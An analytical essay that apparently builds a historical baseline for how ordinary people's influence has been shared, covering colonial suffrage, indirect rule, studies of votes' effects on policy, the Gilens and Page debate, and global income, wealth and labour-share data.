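The equation measures the gap without explaining it. A likely reason is that the reforms reached people with less money and schooling, who found it harder to travel to the polling station and were less familiar with the contest between candidates. In 1951, more than four in five Indians could not read. Social pressure may have kept others away, especially women and members of low castes. Part of the gap may also come from the data. Districts kept the electoral rolls and may have differed in how many eligible people they registered. Nobody votes in a seat with a single candidate, so Cassan and colleagues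 also examined turnout in contested seats alone.

In 1951, most Indian adults could vote for a national government for the first time, but fewer than half of all adults did (22% of the population).

Cassan and colleagues found no significant increase in political competition from either reform in the districts with more new voters. These districts did not have more candidates per seat or a smaller share of Congress winners, and after 1950 their sitting politicians were, if anything, more likely to be re-elected. The districts got more spending on primary education or more schools, though the data cover only some provinces.

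Because the two reforms had similar effects, Cassan and colleagues see continuity between colonial and independent India. They contrast this with the historian Ornit Shani's view that universal suffrage, and compiling the electoral rolls for it, made a fundamental break. Their evidence is good on how voters and candidates behaved but weaker on whether there was a break, because similar turnout before and after independence doesn't make the elections equally important. The politicians elected in 1937, for example, could not keep India out of the Second World War.

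### Settlers who voted and subjects who did not

In some colonies, Europeans had full voting rights but most of the population did not. French troops took Algiers in 1830 and needed about forty years to conquer the rest of Algeria. France then governed the settled north as a set of French departments, and its European citizens elected deputies to the parliament in Paris. Muslims were French subjects, but they could normally become citizens only if they gave up Islamic family law, and very few did.

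In 1947 France created an Algerian assembly with 120 seats. One electoral college, made up of Europeans and a small number of Muslims, filled 60 of them, and a second college of Muslim men filled the other 60. Algeria had nearly one million European inhabitants and almost eight million Muslims, so the settlers had about eight times as much representation per head. Officials also rigged the second college's vote in 1948. An index that scores only mainland France records universal suffrage in these years and leaves out Algeria's Muslims.

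In a dataset of when countries gained self-government, South Africa's date hides the same inequality in another way, because it marks when white South Africans gained self-government. The country became a self-governing dominion in 1910, when about a fifth of its people were white. Outside the Cape, almost no Black South Africans could vote, and in 1936 Parliament removed the Black men of the Cape from the common electoral roll.

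The Congo Free State had no electorate and no assembly. From 1885 to 1908 it belonged personally to King Leopold II of Belgium, with the approval of the other European powers. He ruled by decree and never visited, and the Belgian parliament had no authority over the territory until Belgium annexed it in 1908. Our World in Data classifies Belgium as a liberal democracy in 1900, although its king was then an absolute ruler over a population probably larger than Belgium's own. The classification is defensible for Belgians, but a ruler's record at home may be a poor guide to how he governs people elsewhere.

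### Local rulers under indirect rule

Colonial powers rarely had enough officials to govern every village directly. Under indirect rule, they left local rulers in place, or appointed new ones, and governed through them. In Northern Nigeria, the British administrator Frederick Lugard kept the Muslim emirs after conquering their states in the early 1900s. The emirs still ran courts and collected taxes, keeping part of the revenue to fund their administrations. A British official, the resident, gave "advice" that emirs could seldom refuse, and the governor could depose them.

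An emir lost his independence under this system but kept a good deal of power over his subjects, who could not vote for either the emir or the governor. Their position may even have worsened. A ruler who could be overthrown in a revolt had a reason to keep his followers content, and that reason weakened once British troops protected him. This resembles Kulveit and colleagues' example of the rentier state, except that the outside support was soldiers instead of oil money. In parts of south-eastern Nigeria that had never had powerful chiefs, the British created them by giving warrants to selected men.

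The Indian princes had a similar arrangement. They ruled about a quarter of India's people in the 1930s, and the provincial elections of 1921 and 1937 were not held in their territories. A researcher who asked only whether Indians held office in these states would record a high level of local influence, even though a few hundred princes and their courts held most of it and most of their subjects had very little.

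### How colonies change the average

Some datasets, such as Polity, a widely used series of democracy and autocracy scores, avoid these cases by covering only independent states. V-Dem includes many colonies. The choice has a large effect on any historical average, as Britain and India in 1937 show.

About 31 million of Britain's roughly 47 million people could vote at the time. In the provinces of British India, about 33 million of roughly 280 million people could vote. The princely states had about 90 million more people.

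| Who is in the average | Share of people with a vote |
|---|---|
| Britain only | About 66% |
| Britain and the Indian provinces, as two equal countries | About 39% |
| Britain and the Indian provinces, by population | About 20% |
| The same, with the princely states | About 15% |

Even the last figure is generous, since it counts a vote for a provincial assembly in Madras as equal to a vote for the House of Commons. V-Dem's suffrage measure covers only national elections, so it would exclude most of these Indian voters.

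Leaving colonies out of a dataset can also reverse the direction of a trend. Suppose three independent states score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 for democracy, and a colony scores 0.1. The colony becomes independent and its score rises to 0.3. The average for independent states falls from 0.6 to 0.525, because a fourth, low-scoring state has joined them. The average for all four territories rises from 0.475 to 0.525. Nobody lost influence, but a researcher who counted only independent states would report a decline. This is a risk for the 1960s, when the data gained dozens of new states, many of which soon came under authoritarian rule.

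A better dataset would still miss the influence that people in one country have over another. In 1910, about 7.7 million British men could vote for the House of Commons. The Secretary of State for India answered to the Commons, so each voter had a very small say in governing some 300 million people. Few voters thought about India at elections, but organised groups used their influence in Parliament to shape policy in India. In the 1890s, Lancashire's cotton industry secured a tax on cloth from Indian mills, which stopped India's import duty from giving those mills an advantage. The settler colonies, by contrast, had been free to tax British goods since 1859, according to the notes from Etemad's course.

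An Indian peasant in 1910 had no comparable say over Britain, or over the duty on his own clothes. But humans made all of these decisions, so aggregate human influence was complete in both countries, as it would have been if Indians had governed Britain.

### What did independence change?

Independence gave a country's own government the final decision on its laws, taxes and wars. Whether ordinary people also gained influence depended on the kind of government. India held a general election under universal suffrage within five years of independence. Pakistan, which had been part of the same colony, held direct provincial elections in the early 1950s, but the army seized power in 1958, and Pakistanis did not vote in a direct national election until 1970.

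Countries' influence over one another also remained unequal. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble and sets conditions on the loans, votes depend largely on the size of a member's economy. Britain has about 4% of the votes and India about 2.6%, although India has about twenty times as many people. Per person, Britain therefore has roughly thirty times as many votes as India. The United States has about 16.5%, and since the most important decisions need 85%, it can block them alone.

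Every member of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly, so a state of ten thousand people has the same vote as India. More than 80 former colonies have joined. The Security Council makes the binding decisions on war and sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto them. Britain and France had the two largest overseas empires when they received their vetoes in 1945. India has never had a veto, and neither has any country in Africa or Latin America.

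## Does the vote give ordinary people influence over policy?

The right to vote is a resource, and by Dahl's test it amounts to influence only if a government acts differently because people have it. To check this, some researchers follow groups that gained or lost the vote and compare what they received with what similar people received elsewhere. Others study people who can already vote, and compare what they told pollsters they wanted with what the government then did. Most studies of gaining or losing the vote find sizeable effects on schools, health and local budgets. The opinion studies find much weaker evidence that ordinary people influence policy, and political scientists still disagree about how to interpret them.

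### Women's votes and child deaths in the United States

American women gained the vote at different times in different states. Wyoming, then a territory, gave it to them in 1869. By the time the Nineteenth Amendment imposed women's suffrage on the whole country in 1920, 29 of the 48 states already had some form of it. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), the economist Grant Miller used these dates to see whether child mortality and public spending changed when women began to vote. In simplified form, his equation is:

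log(child deaths) = b × (women can vote) + state effect + year effect + state trend + error

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Mississippi and Oregon. The year effect removes anything that changed nationwide, such as a medical discovery. The state trend accounts for mortality already falling faster in some states. The coefficient *b* is the change that remains when a suffrage law takes effect.

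Child mortality fell by 8–15% after women's suffrage laws passed, and local spending on public health rose by about 35%. The spending figure is less certain, because *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2006), a preliminary draft, put the rise in state and local health spending at roughly 20%. The money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families to boil milk and water, wash their hands and keep meat cold. The draft also reports that deaths fell only from childhood infections such as diphtheria and diarrhoeal disease, as one would expect if hygiene was the cause.

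States that chose to let women vote may have been improving children's health anyway. However, Miller found no unusual change in child mortality just before the laws passed. The effects were also similar in states that accepted women's suffrage only because the amendment required it, which makes this explanation less likely.

Politicians responded to women's suffrage before they knew how women would vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the federal Children's Bureau over $1 million a year for maternal and child health. One historian whom Miller quotes attributes the Act's passage mainly to "fear of being punished at the polls". Congress let the programme lapse in 1929, after it had become clear that women did not vote as a bloc.

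Giving women the vote widened the gap between white and Black schools. Carruthers and Wanamaker attribute up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment. But most Black southerners, women included, still could not vote, and white schools gained far more than Black ones.

### Losing the vote in the American South

Between 1870 and 1910, eleven southern states adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and similar restrictions on voting. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties usually have similar soil, crops and wages, so if they diverge when only one state changes its voting law, the law is a likely cause.

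| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Overall turnout | Down 8–22% for each type of law |
| Democratic share of the vote | Up 1–7% |
| Teachers per child in Black schools | Down 10–23% |
| Teachers per child in white schools | No significant change |
| Value of farmland per acre | Up 3.5% |
| Black population | Down about 4% |

Land values rose even though workers were leaving, which should have made labour more expensive and land less profitable. Naidu argues that landowners expected to pay less for other people's schools and may also have gained from harsher discrimination against Black workers. Using an economic model, he calculates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income while landowners gained 12%. Poor whites, some of whom also lost the vote, benefited little. These income figures depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the school figures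 come fairly directly from the records.

The drop in turnout that Naidu found suggests that some Black men were still voting when the laws passed. The political scientist V. O. Key held that the laws mostly confirmed an exclusion that fraud and violence had already achieved. He was partly right, since attacks on Black voters had begun decades earlier. But in 1876 about three-quarters of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and South Carolina, and a Black congressman from North Carolina served until 1901. If violence had already reduced Black voting before the laws passed, Naidu's estimates understate the harm of losing the vote altogether.

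### The Voting Rights Act

Congress reversed much of this in 1965. The Voting Rights Act removed literacy tests in seven of the eleven southern states, according to NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary of research by the economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington. In those seven states, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968. In the other southern states it rose from 60% to 71.4%.

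Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, tested whether public spending shifted toward the new voters. State budgets were growing anyway, so they could not simply compare spending before and after 1965. Instead, they compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations and checked whether the spending gap between them changed more in states where literacy tests had ended than in southern states that had never relied on them. Economists call this method a triple difference. The version of the paper published in 2014 applies it over 20 years.

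Counties in former literacy-test states gained an additional 5% in state transfers per person over the following decade and a half for every extra ten percentage points of Black population. The average county in those states gained 12.4%. These gains were substantial because nearly 40% of local government revenue in the South came from the state. Almost three-quarters of the transfers went to education. Across counties, a 1% rise in turnout was associated with a rise of about 1% in transfers.

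The officials who sent this money were nearly all white. The South had no Black governors in these years and few Black state legislators. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, was openly courting Black voters by the 1970s. The economic historian Gavin Wright describes similar changes in local government, where Black neighbourhoods got paved roads and street lights and cities hired more Black police officers and firefighters. Counting Black officeholders in 1970 would have missed most of this influence.

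However, roads and school grants are easy to share out. As Cascio and Washington point out, a governor can pave streets in both Black and white districts, but a legislator voting on a contested bill has to disappoint somebody. The new voters may have had less effect on such decisions.

### Brazil's voting machines

Poor people in Brazil had the legal right to vote but often failed to cast a valid ballot. In 1998 a voter in São Paulo faced 1,265 candidates for the state legislature. Voters using paper ballots had to write down a candidate's name or number, and in the 1991 census 23% of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials could not assign blank or wrongly completed ballots to anyone, so these votes had no effect.

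The electoral authority developed an electronic voting machine to speed up the count. It had a keypad like a telephone's, showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters when they typed a number that matched no candidate. There were too few machines for everyone in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, Fujiwara (2015) compared municipalities just above that cutoff with otherwise similar ones just below it. The machines turned wasted votes equal to more than 10% of turnout into valid ones. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate, and left-wing parties gained vote share.

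Fujiwara had to compare whole states to find out whether policy changed, because the votes were for state legislatures. Suppose 70% of one state's voters live in municipalities above the line and 30% of another's do. The first state gets most of its new effective voters in 1998, and the second gets most of them in 2002, when machines reached everyone. If the votes matter, health spending should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. Some other cause would be unlikely to produce the same reversal at the same two elections.

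Giving about a tenth of Brazilian voters an effective vote raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, or 34% over eight years. Among mothers with little schooling, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by seven percentage points, and low-weight births fell by half a percentage point. Fujiwara found no such improvement among more educated mothers, who relied more on private care.

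*Free or fair elections?*, another study of the machines' introduction, finds that they stopped officials from adding false votes during the count but made voting twice relatively more attractive. Some of the change in health policy could therefore come from cleaner counting rather than from more people being able to complete a ballot. The policy change is still evidence that valid votes affect policy, but it is weaker evidence about the particular people whom paper ballots had excluded.

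### Why is democracy's effect on inequality so hard to find?

*Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found no robust effect of democracy on inequality, although it seems reasonable to expect democracy to make countries more equal if the vote brings poor people schools and clinics. The study used data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 to compare those that became democratic with those that did not, allowing for permanent differences between countries. Democracy was associated with a long-run rise of about 16% in tax revenue as a share of GDP, so a country collecting 20% of GDP would end up collecting about 23%.

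The expectation comes from a model that Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981. Everyone pays the same tax rate *t*, and the government divides the revenue equally. Taxation also wastes some income, a share C(*t*) of the average. A person with income *y*, in a country with average income *m*, ends up with:

(1 − *t*)*y* + *tm* − C(*t*)*m*

This is highest where the extra waste from a slightly higher tax, C′(*t*), equals 1 − *y*/*m*. People with above-average incomes want no tax, and the further someone's income is below the average, the more tax they want. Under majority rule the voter with the middle income gets their preferred rate.

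Suppose a country has three groups of equal size with incomes of 2, 3 and 7, so the average is 4, and the waste is *t*²/2. If only the richest group votes, the tax is zero. If everyone votes, the middle group chooses 25%, and incomes become about 2.4, 3.1 and 6.1. Extending the vote to everyone reduces inequality, as Meltzer and Richard predicted.

Acemoglu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the incomes are 0, 4 and 8. The average is still 4, but the middle voter now earns exactly that and wants no tax. Everyone can vote, the median voter decides the outcome, and the poorest third still has nothing. Unchanged inequality therefore doesn't show that the median voter lacks influence, because that voter may not want much redistribution.

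Elite capture is another explanation. A landed elite that loses its legal monopoly on power can keep deciding policy after everyone has the vote by spending more on lobbying, party machines and control of the local police. Acemoglu and colleagues found that inequality tended to rise after democratisation where land ownership was very unequal, which they read as a sign of partial capture. But inequality can also rise when people whom the old regime had shut out of skilled jobs or business gain access to them and some do much better than others.

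The data cannot separate these explanations well. Measures of inequality are poor in many countries, and Acemoglu and colleagues looked for robust correlations and did not claim to estimate a causal effect. The contrast with the American studies is also partly geographical, because research on wider suffrage in Europe has generally found smaller effects on public spending, and sometimes none.

### What Gilens and Page measured

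In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whose opinions government policy followed in the United States, where nearly all adult citizens had the vote. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific proposed change in national policy, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

For every question, they estimated support among people at the 50th percentile of income, whom they call average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, whom they use as a stand-in for economic elites. People at the 90th percentile are comfortable professionals more often than billionaires, so "the affluent" is a better name for them. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and combined them into one number:

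alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

A group that only somewhat favoured or opposed a change counted as half a group. Because of the logarithms, the second group on a side adds more than the tenth does.

Gilens and Page then estimated how well each of these predicted adoption, alone and together. They scaled every predictor to run from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three |
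|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

As Bashir (2015) notes in a critique of the study, each predictor has a significant positive effect when it is the only one in the model. The estimate for average citizens drops sharply when the model also includes the other two. Average citizens' preferences looked influential mainly because they resembled those of the affluent, with a correlation of 0.78 across the questions.

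This is the source of the widely repeated claim that average Americans have ["near-zero" influence](). The coefficient compares proposals that had similar support from the affluent and interest groups but different levels of support from average citizens. Those with more support from average citizens were hardly any more likely to be adopted. This does not mean that average citizens rarely got what they wanted. The estimate has a standard error of 0.08, so the data are compatible with a coefficient as high as about 0.19, which would still be far below the coefficient for the affluent.

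The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Even the affluent failed to get most of the changes they strongly supported, because American institutions make any change difficult. All three predictors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so much of it was due to other factors.

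### Getting your way without having influence

Suppose a government decides on 100 proposals, and the middle and the affluent agree on 90 of them. The table shows three ways it might decide. The last column shows how many decisions would change if the middle reversed its opinion on every proposal and the affluent kept theirs.

| How the government decides | Affluent get their way | Middle gets its way | Decisions that change |
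|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the affluent | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Follows the middle | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Follows both if they agree, otherwise flips a coin | 95 | 95 | About 50 |

Under the government that follows the affluent, people in the middle get what they want 90% of the time but have no influence, so their power is zero by Dahl's formula. They would probably still say in a survey that the system works quite well.

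A researcher can tell which government this is only from the ten disagreements, not from the 90 shared opinions, and a few errors in recording those disagreements would be enough to confuse one government with another. The argument about Gilens and Page involves the same difficulty.

### Do the rich win when the middle disagrees?

*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, re-examines the same 1,779 questions. Majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on about 90% of them and disagreed on 185. The affluent got their way on 53% of those 185 and the middle on 47%, or roughly 98 against 87. That looks much more like the result of coin flips than like rule by the rich. The poor did worse when they were the only group in favour of a change.

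Peter Enns had made a related argument in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Two groups can differ in how much they support each proposal and still rank the proposals in the same order. If one tax cut has the support of 70% of affluent people and 60% of middle-income people, and another has the support of 50% of affluent people and 40% of middle-income people, a government that adopts the more popular cut will choose the same one whichever group it follows. Enns concluded that even where the groups diverged, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed middle-income people.

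Gilens replied that year in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. He accepted that the middle and the affluent often want the same things, as he and Page had written in the original study. But he objected that people who get their way only because someone more powerful agrees with them have no protection when the agreement ends. The worked example supports his objection, since it shows that people can get their way often without having any influence.

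The 53% figure is harder to dismiss because it comes from cases where the two groups disagreed. Gilens and Page objected in 2016 that counting majorities discards too much information. A proposal supported by 51% of middle-income people and 85% of the affluent counts as agreement, despite the 34-point gap. In his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens had separately examined questions where support differed by more than ten percentage points. On those, policy still followed the views of the affluent and had almost no relation to those of middle-income people.

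Success rates also count a group as winning whenever a change it opposes fails, whatever the reason. Most proposed changes fail, so the group opposing a change usually wins, even if nobody in government listens to it. Suppose the affluent favour 100 changes that the middle opposes, and the government adopts 35. The middle has "won" 65 times, but Congress may have dropped those proposals because of a filibuster or lack of time. Nearly equal success rates can therefore occur when influence is unequal, although they don't show that it is.

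Comparing middle-income with affluent citizens also leaves out interest groups, so it doesn't cover cases in which both lose to an industry lobby. Gilens and Page found almost no correlation between the positions of interest groups and the wishes of average citizens, and business groups tended slightly to oppose what average citizens wanted.

### Could measurement error explain the result?

Bashir's objection is statistical. Gilens and Page had to estimate the preferences of the middle and the affluent from survey samples, so both measures contain errors. When two such predictors are closely correlated, a regression can attribute the effect of one to the other. In Bashir's simulations, the model tended to underestimate the influence of people at the 50th percentile by a wide margin.

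The correlation between the views of the affluent and the middle magnifies the effect of measurement error, as a rough calculation shows. A correlation of 0.78 means that the views of the affluent account for about 61% of the variation in the views of the middle (0.78 squared). The regression estimates the middle's separate influence from the remaining 39%. If random error makes up 10% of the total variation in the middle's measured preferences, it makes up about a quarter of that remainder, and the estimated influence shrinks by about a quarter.

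On these assumptions, random error alone would not reduce a large effect to 0.03 unless it accounted for nearly all of the remaining 39%. But the errors may not be independent, since the estimates for the two income groups come from the same respondents and the same fitted curve. Shared errors can distort the results in ways this calculation doesn't capture.

Gilens and Page anticipated part of the criticism. Their model corrects for measurement error, and they argued that their measure of elites was less accurate than their measure of average citizens, because the 90th income percentile is a poor stand-in for the very rich. This should make elites look less influential than they are. Both sides may be right, in which case the study underestimates the influence of both average citizens and the very rich, and overestimates the influence of the merely affluent.

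The safest reading is that Gilens and Page showed that American policy has a stronger independent relation to affluent opinion than to middle-income opinion. They did not establish that the middle has no influence, and the two groups clearly disagreed so rarely that the data may not be enough to determine how much it has. Part of any correlation may also run from policy to opinion, because politicians and newspapers persuade people of all incomes to support policies that are already on their way to adoption.

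### Unequal responsiveness in Europe

A similar pattern to the American one appears in Germany, where parties receive substantial public funding and unions are stronger. *Not Just Money* (2021), by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, compared several hundred survey questions from 1980 to 2013 with later federal policy. Decisions followed the opinions of better-off Germans and had no positive relation to those of the poor when the two groups disagreed. Private campaign donations can therefore hardly be the whole cause. University graduates hold most seats in the Bundestag and poorer Germans vote less often, and both might contribute.

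Such a bias should be even less likely in Norway. In *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy* (2023), Ruben Mathisen studied 603 issues from 1966 to 2014 and found that policy there also followed the preferences of affluent and well-educated citizens more closely than those of others, although people on low incomes seem to have kept some influence over economic policy. If they did, the reason may be that strong unions and parties with working-class roots give poorer voters a say on the issues those organisations care about most.

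In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared about thirty European countries and found that policy matched the wishes of high-income citizens slightly more often than those of low-income citizens. They measured agreement between opinion and policy, which is closer to the success rates of Branham, Soroka and Wlezien than to the regressions of Gilens and Page. The small gap is good evidence that poorer Europeans do not live under policies they overwhelmingly reject, but it is much weaker evidence about whether their opinions caused those policies.

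The direction of the bias is fairly consistent across these countries, but its size depends heavily on the method. Researchers tend to find small gaps when they count how often each group gets its way, and large gaps when they estimate the separate effect of each group's opinion. We would expect this difference between methods where income groups mostly agree.

### How much influence does the median citizen have?

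The research on suffrage and the research on opinion can both be right, because they measure different changes. In Dahl's notation, they estimate:

M(vote) = P(policy, if the group can vote) − P(policy, if it cannot)

M(opinion) = P(policy, if the group favours it) − P(policy, if the group opposes it), with the views of other groups held fixed

A Black community in Alabama in 1970 could have a large M(vote), since the state paid more towards its schools once its residents could register. Its M(opinion) on a bill about oil prices could still be close to zero. Politicians may give voters enough to keep their support, then follow donors, lobbies or their own convictions on the many questions few people will remember at the next election.

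The groups in the suffrage studies also had advantages that the median citizen lacks. Black southerners and less educated Brazilians had urgent needs that the government had neglected, and politicians could direct school grants or clinics to them. Middle-income Americans are not concentrated in one area, form no obvious bloc and mostly agree with the affluent. The 34% rise in Brazilian health spending is therefore not a good measure of how much their votes influence policy.

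A coefficient of 0.03 also does not show that the median citizen has no influence. Gilens and Page studied only people who had the vote, so their data cannot show what happens when people lack it. Naidu's data include people without the vote, and in that case Black schools lost teachers while white schools did not.

The evidence supports a ranking more firmly than any number. A citizen with a vote usually has more influence than a similar person without one, and less than an affluent citizen or an organised lobby in the same country. For a historical baseline, this means that the spread of suffrage in the twentieth century was a real gain for the median person, but the share of adults who can vote exaggerates how equal influence became. (The middle of the income ranking is also only an approximation to the median person, whom this baseline defines by influence.)

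How often people get their way is a poor measure of that share. In the example with 100 proposals, the middle has no influence, but it gets its way on 90% of them because the affluent agree with it. If the affluent changed their minds about half of those shared proposals, the middle's success rate would fall to 45% with no change in its influence.

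## How unequally was influence over the economy and culture shared?

Between 1865 and 1910, only the top 20% of male property owners in Sweden could vote, and each had between one and 100 votes depending on his assets, income and taxes. Chancel and Piketty (2021), in *Global Income Inequality, 1820-2020*, treat this as an extreme case of a political system based on property. Sweden later gave every adult one equal vote. But most people influence what an economy produces through their spending, and no country has given every adult an equal amount to spend.

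### Spending as an unequal vote

A baker who sells out of white rolls and throws away brown ones will bake more white rolls the next day. She orders more white flour, the miller needs different grain, and in time farmers change what they plant. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Frank Fetter compared this process to a democracy in which every penny carries a vote. Consumer spending meets Dahl's test for power fairly well, since it changes what producers do. But a household with ten times the income can redirect ten times as much production, so a person's share of income roughly measures their influence over production.

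Chancel and Piketty estimated world income shares since 1820 from tax records, household surveys, inheritance records and national accounts. The World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality*, from the same research group, continues the series to 2025. The ratio in the table is the average income in the top tenth divided by the average income in the bottom half.

| Year | Bottom half's share of world income | Top tenth's share | Ratio per person | Source |
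|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 14% | 50% | 18 | Chancel and Piketty |
| 1910 | 7% | 60% | 41 | Chancel and Piketty |
| 1980 | 6% | 52% | About 43 (from the rounded shares) | World Inequality Report |
| 2020 | 7% | 55% | 38 | Chancel and Piketty |
| 2025 | 8% | 53% | 31 | World Inequality Report |

In 1820, the top tenth received 50% of all income, or 5% for each 1% of humanity. The bottom half received 14%, or 0.28% for each 1% of humanity. If every unit of income bought one vote on production, a person in the top tenth had about 18 votes (5 divided by 0.28) for each one held by a person in the bottom half. The same calculation for 2025 gives 33 (5.3 divided by 0.16). The published figure is 31 because it is calculated from unrounded incomes ($159,300 and $5,100 a year).

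Small changes in the ratio mean little. Chancel and Piketty had put the bottom half's share in 1980 at 5%, which gave a ratio of 53, so a revision of about one percentage point lowered the ratio by roughly ten. They also counted income per head, while the newer report counts it per adult. That difference alone raises the bottom half's recent share by about one percentage point.

The data before 1910 are much weaker. Chancel and Piketty give figures only for 1820, 1850, 1880 and 1910, and where a country has no records they assume that inequality within it rose slowly, as it did in the European countries with records. They also tried assuming that it stayed flat and found almost the same rise in global inequality. Most of that rise came from the widening gap between countries, which is better documented.

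As that gap widened, European buyers determined more of what the world produced. Chancel and Piketty cite a calculation by the historian Kenneth Pomeranz that by 1830 Britain's imports of cotton, wood and sugar required more than 10 million hectares of land, at least one and a half times all the cultivable land in the United Kingdom. Enslaved people grew much of the cotton and sugar, but they had almost no money, so they had no influence as buyers over what the fields produced. Military and colonial coercion also shaped production. Chancel and Piketty consider it the main reason that China and India's share of world manufacturing fell from 53% in 1800 to 5% in 1900.

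People in the bottom half did become much richer in absolute terms. World income per person rose about sixteenfold between 1800 and 2025, while the average income in the bottom half fell from 28% of the world average to 16%. These figures imply that the average person in the bottom half can buy roughly nine times as much as in 1800, but has a smaller share of the total influence over what is produced. This looks a lot like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, except that the influence went to richer people rather than to machines.

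### What consumers don't decide

Income overstates the choice that poor people have. A family that spends most of its money on rice adds to the demand for rice and can sometimes change shops, but it can't credibly threaten to stop buying. A rich family can postpone buying a new car for years, so its spending gives it more bargaining power per dollar.

Saving, however, makes consumption less unequal than income, because rich people don't spend all their income on goods. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) found that the average person in the top tenth consumed about 40 times as much as the average person in the bottom half in 2000, but only 18 times as much in 2025. Over the same period, the bottom half's share of world consumption rose from 7% to 12%. Much of this change came from growth in Asia. The average person in India consumed about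 one-sixteenth as much as the average American in 2000 and now consumes about one-eighth.

Saving probably explains only part of the difference between 18 and 31. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues use consumption surveys, with modelled figures for countries that lack them. Surveys tend to miss very rich people, and the World Inequality Report also uses tax records, which capture more of the very rich. Still, consumption is the more direct measure of influence over everyday goods, and by that measure influence has become considerably more equal since 2000.

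Governments also buy a large part of what an economy produces, including schools, roads and weapons. Political decisions determine what governments buy, so a poor citizen's vote may affect these purchases more than that citizen's spending affects the market, although governments tend to respond more to the affluent. Consumer spending therefore directs only part of the economy, and that part varies in size by country. Consumers buy around 70% of output in the United States but only about 40% in China, where investment takes a much larger share.

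Consumers can choose only among products that somebody has decided to make. Those decisions depend on who owns firms and finances new ones, so wealth matters more here than income. According to the World Inequality Report, the top tenth of adults own 75% of the world's wealth, the top 1% alone own 37%, and the bottom half own 2%. On average, a member of the top tenth has about $1 million, more than 150 times as much as a member of the bottom half, who has about $6,500. The richest adults, roughly 56,000 people, own more than the poorest 2.8 billion combined.

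These wealth shares are only a rough guide to control. A house counts as wealth but gives its owner no say over how businesses are run, and a worker whose pension fund owns stock rarely decides how the fund votes. A founder with special voting stock may control a company while owning a small part of it. Wealth shares could therefore overstate or understate how concentrated control is, but the bottom half clearly has very little of it.

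Estimates of world wealth don't go back as far as those of world income. But inheritance records for Britain, France and Sweden, which begin around 1800 or earlier, suggest that the richest tenth there owned close to nine-tenths of private wealth just before the First World War. Chancel and Piketty argue that owners normally lend to poorer people instead of giving up assets, and invest so as to keep control of the most valuable stages of production. Armies protected these arrangements in the colonies.

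### Is labour's share of income really stable?

Kulveit and colleagues cite the Penn World Table, a dataset on national incomes, for their claim that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. The table's American series, which FRED publishes as *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, starts in 1950 at about 63%, so it can't support a claim about a whole century.

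In 1961, the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the constancy of labour's share of income among his "stylized facts" about economic growth. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2017), in *Trends in Factor Shares*, explain that economists then assumed for decades that the share was stable and paid little attention to whether it was, partly because few countries had long data series. Karabarbounis and Neiman assembled data for many countries and found that labour's share of world income had been falling since the early 1980s.

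The claim that labour's share is stable in the United States was reasonable for the second half of the twentieth century, but the share has been hard to call stable since 2000. By the official measure, it stayed between 61% and 65% from the 1950s through the 1990s, according to Conversable Economist's *Behind Declining Labor Share of Income* (2018). It then fell by almost eleven percentage points, from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*) to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) describes that as the lowest level since the series began in 1947.

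That measure covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, and leaves out government, nonprofit organisations and households. But a broader measure also shows a fall. According to Commerce Department figures in the Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, employees' pay and benefits peaked at about 58% of all domestic income in 1970 and had fallen to 49.6% by the third quarter of 2026. That year was on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

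How much American workers have lost depends heavily on the baseline year. Their share of domestic income has fallen by more than eight percentage points since 1970 but hardly at all since 1929, when it was also near half. Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, similarly found that labour's share in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression. Over the long run, the share appears to have risen and then fallen rather than stayed constant.

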